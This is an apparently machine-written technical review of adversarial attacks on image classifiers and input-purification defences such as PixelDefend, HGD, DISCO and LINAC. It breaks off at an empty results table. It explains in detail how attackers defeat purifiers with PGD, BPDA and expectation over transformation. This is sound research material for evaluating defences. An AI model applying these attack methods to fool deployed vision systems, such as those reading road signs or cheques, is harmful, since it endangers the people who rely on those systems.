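# Learned pixel-level and counterattack transformations as defences against adversarial images

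## Adversarial images, input defences and what the attacker knows

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class (such as "cat", "lorry" or "stop sign") and picks the class with the highest score. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. Classifiers mostly tolerate random noise, so the attacker uses a classifier to compute whether raising or lowering each pixel value will make a wrong label more likely. Researchers have studied the problem since 2013, with applications in mind such as banks that read cheque amounts by machine and cars that have to recognise stop signs.

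A defender can retrain the classifier to withstand adversarial images, or leave it unchanged and put a module in front of it that alters every incoming image to try to remove the attack. This module is usually called a purifier, and the classifier without it is the static model. Adding a purifier to a running system is easy, but finding out whether it still works once the attacker knows about it is much harder.

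### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be the classifier, x the original picture and y its true label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition: a picture z is adversarial if its top score belongs to some class other than y, if z lies within a distance ε of x, and if z is still a valid picture. The number ε is the budget. Distance here mostly means the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ norm), so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each red, green or blue value by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. To find z, the attacker tries to solve this problem:

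maximise L(f(z), y) over z, subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε and every value of z between 0 and 1

L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. It is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label.

The standard attack on this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference point for the field. Each step takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, keeps only its sign, moves every colour value by a fixed step α in that direction, and then projects the result (the Π below) back into the allowed range:

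xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(f(xₜ), y) )

In a toy example, a picture has three values, 100, 200 and 3 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. After some steps, the attack has changed them to 107, 195 and 1, and the gradient there is 0.04, −0.002 and −0.13. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so the raw step gives 109, 193 and −1. The first value is now 9 away from its original 100, so the projection pulls it back to 108. The third is not a valid colour and becomes 0. The new picture is 108, 193 and 0, and to first order the loss has risen by 0.04 × 1 + 0.002 × 2 + 0.13 × 1 = 0.174. Real pictures have far more values. A 32 × 32 colour picture from CIFAR-10, a popular test set with ten classes, has 3,072. Even with a gradient of only 0.001 on each, moving every value by the full 8 in the direction of its gradient would raise the loss by about 25, again to first order.

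The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack than PGD, takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This assumes that the model's gradients are useful to the attacker, but a purifier can make them uninformative.

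### What a robustness score measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget, so it depends on the attacker as much as on the defence. When PGD fails on a picture, either no adversarial version exists within the budget or the search missed one. Both cases count as correct, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, which is the share of pictures with no adversarial version within the budget.

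This upper bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 with two variants of PGD that differed mainly in the loss they maximised. Robust accuracy was 89.48% under one and 0.00% under the other. They also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits whose robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which is therefore at most 0.64 points above the true value. Few defences have a proven lower bound, and none of the three early purifiers described below does.

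### Who knows about the purifier

When a purifier g processes images before they reach the model f, the protected system is f(g(x)). Attacks differ in how much of this system they use. An oblivious attack, which some papers call "non-adaptive", targets f alone and ignores g. A transfer attack creates adversarial images using another model, then tries them on the target. A query attack sends images to the protected system and uses its outputs, but no gradients. An adaptive attack is designed against f and g together, with knowledge of how g works.

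The older labels "white-box" and "black-box" blur these differences. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) reported results under "white-box" attacks but acknowledged in a footnote that the correct term was "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini (2018) objected to this practice in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, useful only for showing that some defences fail even against it. Many published defences already withstand oblivious attacks, and any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

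Athalye and Carlini point out that even in the black-box setting, the attacker knows that a defence exists and lacks only its exact parameters. An oblivious score therefore gives very little evidence of security, although one could argue that a secret purifier deserves some credit against people who cannot know about it. The score measures whether the purifier disrupts changes tuned to the static model.

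Defences still score lower against adaptive attacks than against attackers unaware of them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on web-shop pages in which JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy against unaware attackers and 8.3% against an adaptive attack. Adding Gaussian noise gave 39.6% and 12.1%. The uncertainty intervals are wide but do not overlap within either pair.

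### Gradients that lead nowhere

An adaptive attack with PGD needs the gradient of f(g(x)). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how defences can hide useful gradients without removing the adversarial images, which it calls obfuscated gradients. The gradient may be missing or wrong because some operation has no usable derivative ("shattered" gradients). It may change from run to run because the defence uses random numbers. It may also vanish or explode during backpropagation through a very long computation.

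If a purifier rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16, changing a value from 100 to 101 leaves the output at 96. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD makes no progress. But raising the value past 104 does change the output, and an image with changes that large may well fool the system.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round this. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards and, when computing the gradient, substitutes a simple differentiable stand-in. Most purifiers return nearly the picture they received, so the simplest stand-in is the identity, g(x) ≈ x, which gives

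∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the purified picture g(x)

Each step is slightly off, and the attack needs more of them, but the errors mostly cancel out. Against random purifiers, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT). Because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, the attacker runs the defence ten or twenty times at each step, with new random draws, and follows the mean gradient.

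The identity is a poor approximation of some purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG stay close to the identity, but diffusion purifiers, which add noise and then have a generative model remove it, make large structured changes, and BPDA is much less effective against them. A defence may therefore survive BPDA simply because the attacker picked the wrong approximation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that the diffusion purifier DiffPure scored 81.45% on CIFAR-10 under BPDA at 8/255, but 46.84% when they computed gradients through a shortened copy of the denoising process.

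Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones
- attacks without gradients beat attacks with them
- an unlimited budget still fails to reach 100% success
- random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none
- a larger budget does not help the attacker

Any of these signs is good reason for suspicion, but their absence does not rule out obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) note in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases.

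### AutoAttack

Much of the variation between published scores came from badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune.

The first is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or when progress has stalled. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

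The second attack uses the same scheme with a different loss, because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. Suppose the scores for three classes are 30, 10 and 0, and the first class is the true one. Its probability is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, which leaves the attack without a usable gradient. The replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio, is minus the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Here that gives −(30 − 10)/(30 − 0) ≈ −0.67, and multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

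The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a query attack that tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, which may not be enough for purifiers. Running AutoAttack on the static model alone is an oblivious attack. When it is run on the whole system, any gradient obfuscation the purifier causes weakens its three gradient attacks, so the evaluation depends mainly on Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Randomness can also make a purifier look more robust than it is. Lee and Kim measured a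 robust accuracy of 63.60% for DiffPure under AutoAttack, compared with 46.84% under PGD with EOT. A claim of robustness to AutoAttack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which system the evaluators attacked and how they obtained the gradients.

### Retraining the classifier or cleaning the picture

The main alternative to purifiers is adversarial training, which changes the classifier's own parameters θ. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around the attack:

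minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum runs over all allowed changes δ

In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of training images and trains the network on the results. This takes many times as much computation as ordinary training and lowers clean accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, the original model of this kind had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Ordinary networks have well over 90% clean accuracy and close to zero under attack. The 44.04% figure seems reliable because AutoAttack is a much stronger test than the one in the original paper, yet the result was only three points below the 47.04% reported there.

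An input defence leaves the classifier's parameters θ unchanged. In *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019) state its goal as f(g(x)) = y for the clean image x and f(g(z)) = y for the attacked image z. The classifier doesn't need retraining, and one purifier g may serve several classifiers. Later designs such as DISCO, which predicts each clean pixel from features of its neighbours, keep this arrangement.

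The defended model f(g(·)) is itself a classifier, so the same attack problem applies to it, with f(g(z)) in place of f(z). Usually nobody has trained the combination to withstand that attack.

### Three early purifiers

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) is based on the idea that adversarial images lie where natural images are improbable. It uses a PixelCNN, a generative model trained to predict each colour value from the ones before it in reading order. The defence replaces each value in turn with the most probable value within 16 steps of the original. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, this raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. A version combined with adversarial training reached 70%, against 32% for the best earlier defence in the comparison.

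The PixelDefend paper considered attacks on the whole system and judged them unlikely to work. Gradients vanished in the unrolled purifier, and 100 attack images that took ten hours to compute failed to fool the system. The paper also argued that few changes to an image should deceive both the generative model and the classifier, because their parameters were independent. Athalye and colleagues got around the vanishing gradients with BPDA and cut accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

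*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) uses a cruder method. It picks pixels at random, mostly away from the main object, and overwrites each with a random neighbour. It then smooths the image with wavelet denoising, which shrinks its weaker components at several scales. With 100 replacements and a majority vote over ten runs, the defence raised accuracy under one strong oblivious attack from 4.8% to 98.0%, counting only images the classifier had originally got right. In single runs, increasing the replacements from 100 to 10,000 lowered clean accuracy from 98.1% to 80.3% and accuracy under FGSM from 79.7% to 69.1%. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA to reduce the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, at a budget of only 4/255.

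The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) of Liao and colleagues is a trained network, and the reasoning behind it has held up better than the defence. They first trained a denoiser to reproduce the clean pixels. It removed part of the noise, but ImageNet accuracy under oblivious attacks at 4/255 rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The little noise that remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it was nearly as harmful as the original attack. So they changed the training loss to the difference between the classifier's late-layer outputs on the denoised and clean pictures, ‖fₗ(g(z)) − fₗ(x)‖, where fₗ is the output of layer l. Accuracy rose to 75.2%, even though the denoised pictures now contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The network had learned to add changes that favoured the right label, which suggests that restoring the pixels and restoring the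 label are separate goals.

HGD placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It has no random parts and gradients can be computed through it normally, so Athalye and Carlini needed no special technique to attack it. They ran plain PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and accuracy fell to 0%. The earlier scores had depended on attackers ignoring the denoiser.

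### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

These defeats were typical of the period. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, all of which claimed robustness against attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the defeated defences was a set of five image transformations, including JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones. The best of these had kept over 60% accuracy, which the attack reduced to zero. Another was random resizing and padding. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. The two defences that withstood the attacks were both forms of adversarial training.

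Defense-GAN is meant to push pictures back towards natural data by replacing each input with the nearest picture that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the generator's outputs, so even a perfect projection would leave them unchanged. The defence did somewhat better in practice only because its projection was imperfect, and an attack with BPDA still succeeded 45% of the time.

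By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing tools. Many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. Others had maximised a loss whose peak did not correspond to a wrong label.

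One of the thirteen was an input defence that keeps only the strongest frequency components of a picture. Using a differentiable version of it, the attackers needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended classifier. Another defence used deliberately discontinuous activations inside the network, and its accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% to 0.16% when the attackers averaged gradients over 20,000 small variations of the input. No single method worked on every defence, and the attackers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They found the evidence for the defences' underlying ideas inadequate, but did not claim that the ideas were worthless. It seems fair to read an author's own adaptive test as evidence about the attacks that author thought of, and to give more weight to tests by outsiders who set out to break the defence.

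### Purifiers that partly hold

Some purifiers retain part of their robustness under such attacks. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked purifiers that compress a picture and reconstruct it. They used full gradients where available and several adaptive attacks, including BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compressor. With JPEG, accuracy on ImageNet was 5.19% at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. Compressors trained to produce realistic pictures did much better. They fill in plausible texture where they have discarded detail. Raising the adjustable level of realism in one such model, CRDR, increased robust accuracy from 16.30% to 34.50% at 4/255 and from 8.60% to 21.18% at 8/255. The best result at 4/255 was 39.00%, for a model tested only against PGD.

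Räber and colleagues argue that obfuscated gradients do not explain the difference and that realism itself makes the attacker's task harder. They may be right, but their attacks ran for only ten PGD steps unless they stated otherwise, whereas Athalye and colleagues had used between 100 and 10,000. Also, at 16/255, even the best of these purifiers kept less than 8%.

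## Predicting each clean pixel from the features of its neighbours

DISCO (short for "adversarial defense with local implicit functions") is a purifier that recomputes an image one pixel at a time. Its local implicit function is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinate and learned features of the surrounding area, and predicts the colour the pixel had before the attack. Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) adapted DISCO from a model for enlarging photographs and trained it on only 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images.

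### The argument for working locally

Ho and Vasconcelos start from an old hypothesis about vision: natural images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. This part is the image manifold. Their argument has four steps:

1. An attacked image lies just outside the manifold, where the classifier has had no training.
2. The attack leaves the global structure of the image intact, since people would otherwise notice it.
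3. The purifier receives the attacked image, so it only has to find the natural image close by and never has to generate one from nothing.
4. A model of small patches is therefore enough to move the image back onto the manifold.

PixelDefend and the purifiers built on generative networks relied on the same first step, and attackers defeated them. Ho and Vasconcelos suspect these defences failed because they tried to model whole images. Doing so takes very large networks and datasets, and the model may still miss the fine detail that matters under attack.

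Step 3 is the most convincing part of the argument, and it helps explain why DISCO needs so little data. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph contains 177 × 177 = 31,329 different 48 × 48 pixel crops. Most of them overlap heavily, but 16 fit without overlapping, so 50,000 photographs supply 800,000 separate examples of local texture.

Step 1 is less well supported, because some of the images that Defense-GAN's generator produces are adversarial. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a generator is an imperfect model of natural images, but it suggests that an image close to the manifold can still be misclassified.

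The argument also has a gap between steps 2 and 4, because it needs the further premise that attacks leave traces visible within a small patch. An attacker could brighten a region 60 pixels wide by 8 levels out of 255 and fade the change out at the edges. The global structure would survive and every small patch would still look natural, so a model of small patches would have nothing to correct.

Ho and Vasconcelos give some evidence for this in a supplement, where they compared the frequency components of 100 clean images with those of the attacked versions. The relative changes were largest in the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and DISCO removed most of them. However, they divided each change by the size of the clean component, and natural images have weak high frequencies. A change of 2 is 1% of a component of size 200, but 50% of a component of size 4. The measure therefore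 exaggerates how much of the attack is in the fine detail. An attacker who knows about the purifier can also choose a smoother change within the budget.

Step 2 fails outright against attacks that paste a visible patch over part of the picture. Ho and Vasconcelos list patch and one-pixel attacks among those they did not test.

### LIIF, the image-enlarging model

DISCO's architecture comes from LIIF, which Chen, Liu and Wang designed to display a photograph at any resolution (*Learning Continuous Image Representation with Local Implicit Image Function*, 2020). LIIF treats the picture as continuous, so it can compute the colour at any point, including points between pixels.

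An encoder, which is a convolutional network, first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each pixel. Let x be the point whose colour we want, z* the feature vector nearest to it, and v* the position of that vector. The colour is then

I(x) = f(z*, x − v*)

where f is a small network that serves every point of every picture. It has five fully connected layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer.

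Chen and colleagues added three refinements. "Feature unfolding" replaces each feature vector with the combined vectors of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. "Cell decoding" gives f the height and width of the pixel it has to draw, because a larger pixel should summarise a larger area. The "local ensemble" smooths the jumps in colour that can occur when x moves across the picture and the nearest vector changes. LIIF makes four predictions, one from each of the surrounding vectors, and averages them, giving more weight to those from vectors closer to x.

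To train LIIF, Chen and colleagues shrank photographs by random factors between 1 and 4 and had the model predict the original colours. It could then enlarge pictures by a factor of 30, far outside its training range. None of the three refinements contributed much on its own. When doubling the resolution, the full model scored 34.67 dB on a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy. Removing cell decoding, the most useful refinement at that scale, lowered the score to 34.53 dB, which corresponds to a rise of about 3% in the mean squared error.

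Later researchers replaced parts of LIIF with more elaborate components. Nasir, Liu and Mian (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representation-Based Continuous Single Image Super-Resolution*, retrained LIIF, its forerunner MetaSR and four successors under nine different training recipes. At twelvefold enlargement, the best three methods were within 0.01 dB of each other, and the training recipe mattered more than the architecture. The benchmark did not include attacked images, but its results give little reason to expect a newer version of LIIF to be a much better purifier.

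### Training on attacked and clean pairs

Ho and Vasconcelos turned LIIF into a purifier by keeping its structure and changing the training data. The input is an attacked image, and the target is the clean image at the same resolution.

Ho and Vasconcelos made the attacked images by running PGD against an ordinary classifier, with 100 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The classifier was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used all 50,000 training images from each CIFAR dataset and 50 images from each of ImageNet's thousand classes. The network was trained on crops taken from the same place in both images of a pair, for example 48 × 48 pixels on ImageNet. Training took 40 passes through the data on CIFAR and only three on ImageNet, whose larger images yield more crops.

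DISCO is trained with the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the predicted and clean colour values. The classifier is used only to create the attacked images. Liao and colleagues had abandoned this kind of pixel loss when they built HGD. With it, DISCO reached 68.2% accuracy on ImageNet against oblivious attacks at the same budget of 4/255, far above their pixel-trained denoiser. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and attacks were different, but it suggests that a pixel loss can work.

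Ho and Vasconcelos use the word "projection" loosely when they say DISCO learns a projection onto the manifold. When the same features fit several possible clean values, predicting their median minimises the L1 loss. If the clean value was 100 in six out of ten such cases and 120 in the other four, the best prediction is 100. DISCO therefore estimates a typical clean colour for each pixel, and the loss does not require the assembled picture to look natural. A true projection would also leave its own output unchanged, but Ho and Vasconcelos found that passing an image through DISCO again removes more of the attack.

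DISCO learns from its training pairs to correct attacked images, but in use it also receives clean ones. It cannot tell them apart and alters both. This lowers an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5.5 points.

### One pixel, step by step

An attacked CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, and we count its rows and columns from 0. We want the clean colour of the pixel in row 10, column 20.

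The encoder first processes the whole image. It is modelled on EDSR, a network for enlarging images, and consists mainly of 15 residual blocks. Each block applies a 3 × 3 convolution, sets negative values to zero, applies another 3 × 3 convolution and adds the result to the block's input. The encoder keeps the image at its original resolution, so it returns 64 features for each of the 1,024 pixels.

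DISCO then collects the features from rows 9 to 11 and columns 19 to 21. These nine pixels supply 9 × 64 = 576 numbers. Two more numbers give the position of the requested point relative to the nearest input pixel. Here the point is at the pixel's centre, so both are 0. The last two give the height and width of the output pixel, which are both 2/32 = 0.0625 because coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image. The colour network receives these 580 numbers and returns three, the red, green and blue values.

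Suppose a pixel's clean colour is (125, 96, 60) and the attack changes it to (131, 90, 64). The attacked pixel's average error is (6 + 6 + 4)/3 ≈ 5.3. If DISCO predicts (126, 95, 61), the error falls to 1. Training adjusts the encoder and the colour network together to reduce this error over all pixels.

At test time, DISCO runs the encoder once per image and the colour network once per output pixel. Ho and Vasconcelos found that this took 0.011 seconds for a CIFAR image and 0.027 seconds for a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet image on a Titan Xp graphics card.

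### Checking the parameter count

Ho and Vasconcelos report 1.6 million parameters, which can be checked against the layer sizes. *Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution* (2017), which introduced EDSR, uses 64 feature maps in each convolution of its baseline model. EDSR has one convolution before the residual blocks and one after. For the colour network, *Latent Modulated Function for Computational Optimal Continuous Image Representation* (2024) lists LIIF's layers as 580 × 256, three of 256 × 256, and 256 × 3. Each layer also has one bias per output.

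| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 × 64 × 9 + 64 | 1,792 |
| 15 residual blocks | 30 × (64 × 64 × 9 + 64) | 1,107,840 |
| Last convolution | 64 × 64 × 9 + 64 | 36,928 |
| Colour network, input layer | 580 × 256 + 256 | 148,736 |
| Colour network, three hidden layers | 3 × (256 × 256 + 256) | 197,376 |
| Colour network, output layer | 256 × 3 + 3 | 771 |
| Total | | 1,493,443 |

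This comes to 1.5 million, slightly less than reported. A sixteenth residual block would add 73,856 parameters and bring the total to 1,567,299, which rounds to 1.6 million. According to *Self-Organized Residual Blocks for Image Super-Resolution* (2021), the baseline EDSR has 16 blocks. Chen and colleagues used that baseline as LIIF's encoder, and Ho and Vasconcelos built DISCO on the LIIF code. The actual model therefore probably has 16 blocks, which would make the figure of 15 a slip, though an unimportant one.

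The DISCO purifier has few parameters but takes a lot of computation to run, because it never shrinks the image and so uses almost every parameter once per pixel. For a 224 × 224 image, that means about 1.5 million × 50,176 ≈ 75 billion multiplications. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier with some 25 million parameters, needs about 4 billion, so purifying an image takes nearly twenty times as much arithmetic as classifying it.

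Ho and Vasconcelos also use the parameter counts to argue that attacking DISCO takes more memory than training it. The attacker has to compute gradients through the purifier and the classifier, while the defender trains only the purifier. But memory use depends heavily on the intermediate results a network stores, and DISCO stores many of these at full resolution. The comparison also matters little for security, because someone who has the hardware to train DISCO can probably also compute gradients through it.

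### How far each pixel can see

DISCO's colour network uses a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of feature vectors, each of which summarises an area of the image much larger than that neighbourhood.

A 3 × 3 convolution lets a pixel depend on others up to one pixel away, and each further convolution extends this by one pixel. The 30 convolutions in 15 residual blocks therefore reach 30 pixels in every direction, a window 61 pixels wide. EDSR's first and last convolutions widen the window to 65 pixels, and collecting the 3 × 3 neighbourhood widens it to 67. With 16 blocks, the window would be 71 pixels wide.

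A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, so opposite corners are 31 steps apart along each axis. DISCO reaches 33 steps, so every output pixel can depend on every input pixel, and the architecture does not restrict DISCO to local patches on these images. On ImageNet, the window covers 67 × 67 pixels, or about 9% of a 224 × 224 image. That is meaningfully local, although the window can still include a whole face or wheel.

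The main experiment on locality doesn't settle the matter. Ho and Vasconcelos varied the neighbourhood that the colour network receives and tested each version on ImageNet:

| Neighbourhood | Width of input window | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (oblivious AutoAttack, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 65 pixels | 71.22% | 69.52% |
| 3 × 3 | 67 pixels | 72.64% | 68.20% |
| 5 × 5 | 69 pixels | 74.22% | 60.10% |

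Ho and Vasconcelos conclude that small neighbourhoods are enough for the projection, and that larger ones do worse because they are harder to model. They find it somewhat surprising that even a 1 × 1 neighbourhood works. This is less surprising given the encoder, because even the smallest neighbourhood draws on a window 65 pixels wide (assuming 15 blocks), and the experiment changes that width by only four pixels. Clean accuracy also rises as robust accuracy falls, so perhaps larger neighbourhoods let the network reproduce its input more faithfully, including the attack.

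A network with a large receptive field may still make little use of distant pixels. If every convolution gave equal weight to its nine inputs, the influence of an input pixel would spread like a random walk in which each step moves −1, 0 or 1 along an axis. The variance of one step is 2/3, so after 30 layers the standard deviation would be √(30 × 2/3) ≈ 4.5 pixels, and about 95% of the influence along each axis would come from within 9 pixels. Residual blocks also pass their input straight through, which concentrates the influence further. Trained weights are not equal, but the calculation shows that a window of 67 pixels may overstate the region the network uses.

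Training imposes another limit, because on ImageNet the network learned from crops of 48 × 48 pixels and was not trained to relate parts of an image that are further apart. Ho and Vasconcelos also show DISCO's output for a composite of two attacked images, and for an attacked image combined with noise, to illustrate that it treats each neighbourhood separately. These are selected examples without measurements. A better test would restrict the encoder's receptive field, for instance by replacing most of its 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 ones, and measure how much accuracy under attack remains.

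### What the coordinates add

LIIF needs coordinates because it predicts colours at points between the input pixels. A purifier normally returns an image of the same size as its input, so every requested point is the centre of an input pixel. The relative position is then always (0, 0) and the pixel size is the same everywhere, so the coordinates carry no information.

One can see the effect in the first layer of the colour network. Let u be the 576 features, r the relative position, c the pixel size and b the bias. The layer computes

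W₁u + W₂r + W₃c + b = W₁u + (W₃c + b)

because r is zero. The part in brackets is a constant and acts as a new bias. What remains is a fixed set of weights applied to a 3 × 3 neighbourhood at every pixel, which is exactly a 3 × 3 convolution. The later layers work on one pixel at a time and are equivalent to 1 × 1 convolutions. The local ensemble makes no difference either: when the requested point coincides with a feature vector, that vector's prediction gets all the weight.

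When the input and output have the same size, DISCO is an ordinary convolutional denoiser. It consists of EDSR's residual blocks followed by one more 3 × 3 convolution and four 1 × 1 convolutions. The four coordinate and size inputs account for only 4 × 256 = 1,024 of its parameters. DISCO doesn't need these inputs to handle images of different sizes, since any convolutional network that keeps its input's resolution can do that.

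The coordinates matter when the output differs in size from the input. Suppose DISCO turns the 32 × 32 image into one of 64 × 64. Output rows 20 and 21 both take their features from input row 10, but row 20 lies a quarter of an input pixel above the centre of that row and row 21 lies a quarter below. This difference in relative position lets the colour network give them different colours. Later purifiers use this ability to sample colours between the original pixels.

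It is less clear how well DISCO learned to use the relative position. If all its training pairs had matching sizes, as the description suggests, this input was always zero. The gradient for its weights is proportional to the input, so they would have kept their random starting values. Yet Ho and Vasconcelos show outputs between 128 and 512 pixels wide from a single model without retraining. Perhaps training included other scales, or the untrained weights were too small to do visible harm.

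Two baselines from the supplement help show why DISCO works. LIIF, presumably as trained for enlarging images, left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 0.22% under oblivious AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 85.56% for DISCO. The architecture therefore gives almost no protection unless it is trained on attacked images. A plain autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, kept 67.41% but lowered clean accuracy to 76.54%, compared with 89.26% for DISCO. The autoencoder's lower scores may come from the detail it loses in compression, since DISCO works at full resolution throughout, so they don't show that implicit functions help. A fair comparison would use a full-resolution convolutional denoiser trained on the same pairs, but DISCO is already such a denoiser when the output is the same size as the input.

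### LINAC, a network fitted to each image

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, presents LINAC, a defence that relies on pixel coordinates far more than DISCO does. DISCO trains one colour network and uses it for every image, whereas LINAC trains a new network from scratch for each image it receives. This network takes only a pixel's position as input and learns to output the colour at that position, so all its information about the image is stored in its weights.

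For a CIFAR-10 image, LINAC fits a network with five hidden layers of 256 units. Training makes ten passes through the 1,024 pixels in batches of 32, for a total of 320 steps. LINAC then discards the predicted colours and records the activations of the middle hidden layer at every pixel. The classifier receives these 256 numbers per pixel instead of three colour values, so it must be trained on such activations. LINAC therefore cannot protect an existing model, unlike DISCO. Fitting the network takes about as much computation as running the very large classifier that Rusu and colleagues used.

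This encoding is meant to lose the attacker's small changes. The network has about 269,000 parameters to store only 3,072 colour values, so the defence relies on stopping training early and using a middle layer to lose those changes. When Rusu and colleagues trained for 100 passes and used the reconstructed colours, the defence offered no robustness.

LINAC also depends on a private key, a 64-bit number that determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the pixels. Rusu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything except this key. The classifier reached 93.08% clean accuracy with the right key, but averaged about 30% across 100,000 randomly chosen keys, the best of which reached 57%. An attacker without the key therefore cannot run the real transformation, as BPDA requires.

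Rusu and colleagues tested their own defence against increasingly effective attacks. At 8/255, its accuracy was 81.91% under a set of transfer attacks computed on an ordinary classifier. They then adapted BPDA by building ten substitute models with their own keys and with networks that output reconstructed colours. This reduced accuracy to 51.17%. Combining attacks from 23 source models reduced it to 37.04%.

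Rusu and colleagues' most efficient attack keeps LINAC's trained classifier fixed and replaces the fitted network with a single convolutional layer, trained so that the classifier again labels clean images correctly. This substitute system had 95.35% clean accuracy and no robustness to PGD. Adversarial images computed on it reduced the real system's accuracy to 35.32%. The attack completely defeated an older key-based defence that shuffles pixels within small blocks. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attackers who lack the key, not that it is robust.

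## How the pixel predictor fares under attack

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with DISCO in front of it labels about 85% of attacked images correctly when the attacker ignores DISCO, but none when the attacker runs AutoAttack on DISCO and the classifier together. Published scores for DISCO cover most of the range between these two figures, depending on the attack. All the scores below are for a single DISCO stage. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, unless stated otherwise.

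### Attacks that ignore DISCO

Ho and Vasconcelos ran AutoAttack on the static model, passed the resulting images through DISCO and classified the output. Without DISCO, the same images reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to zero.

| Test set | Classifier | Clean accuracy with DISCO | Robust accuracy (oblivious AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
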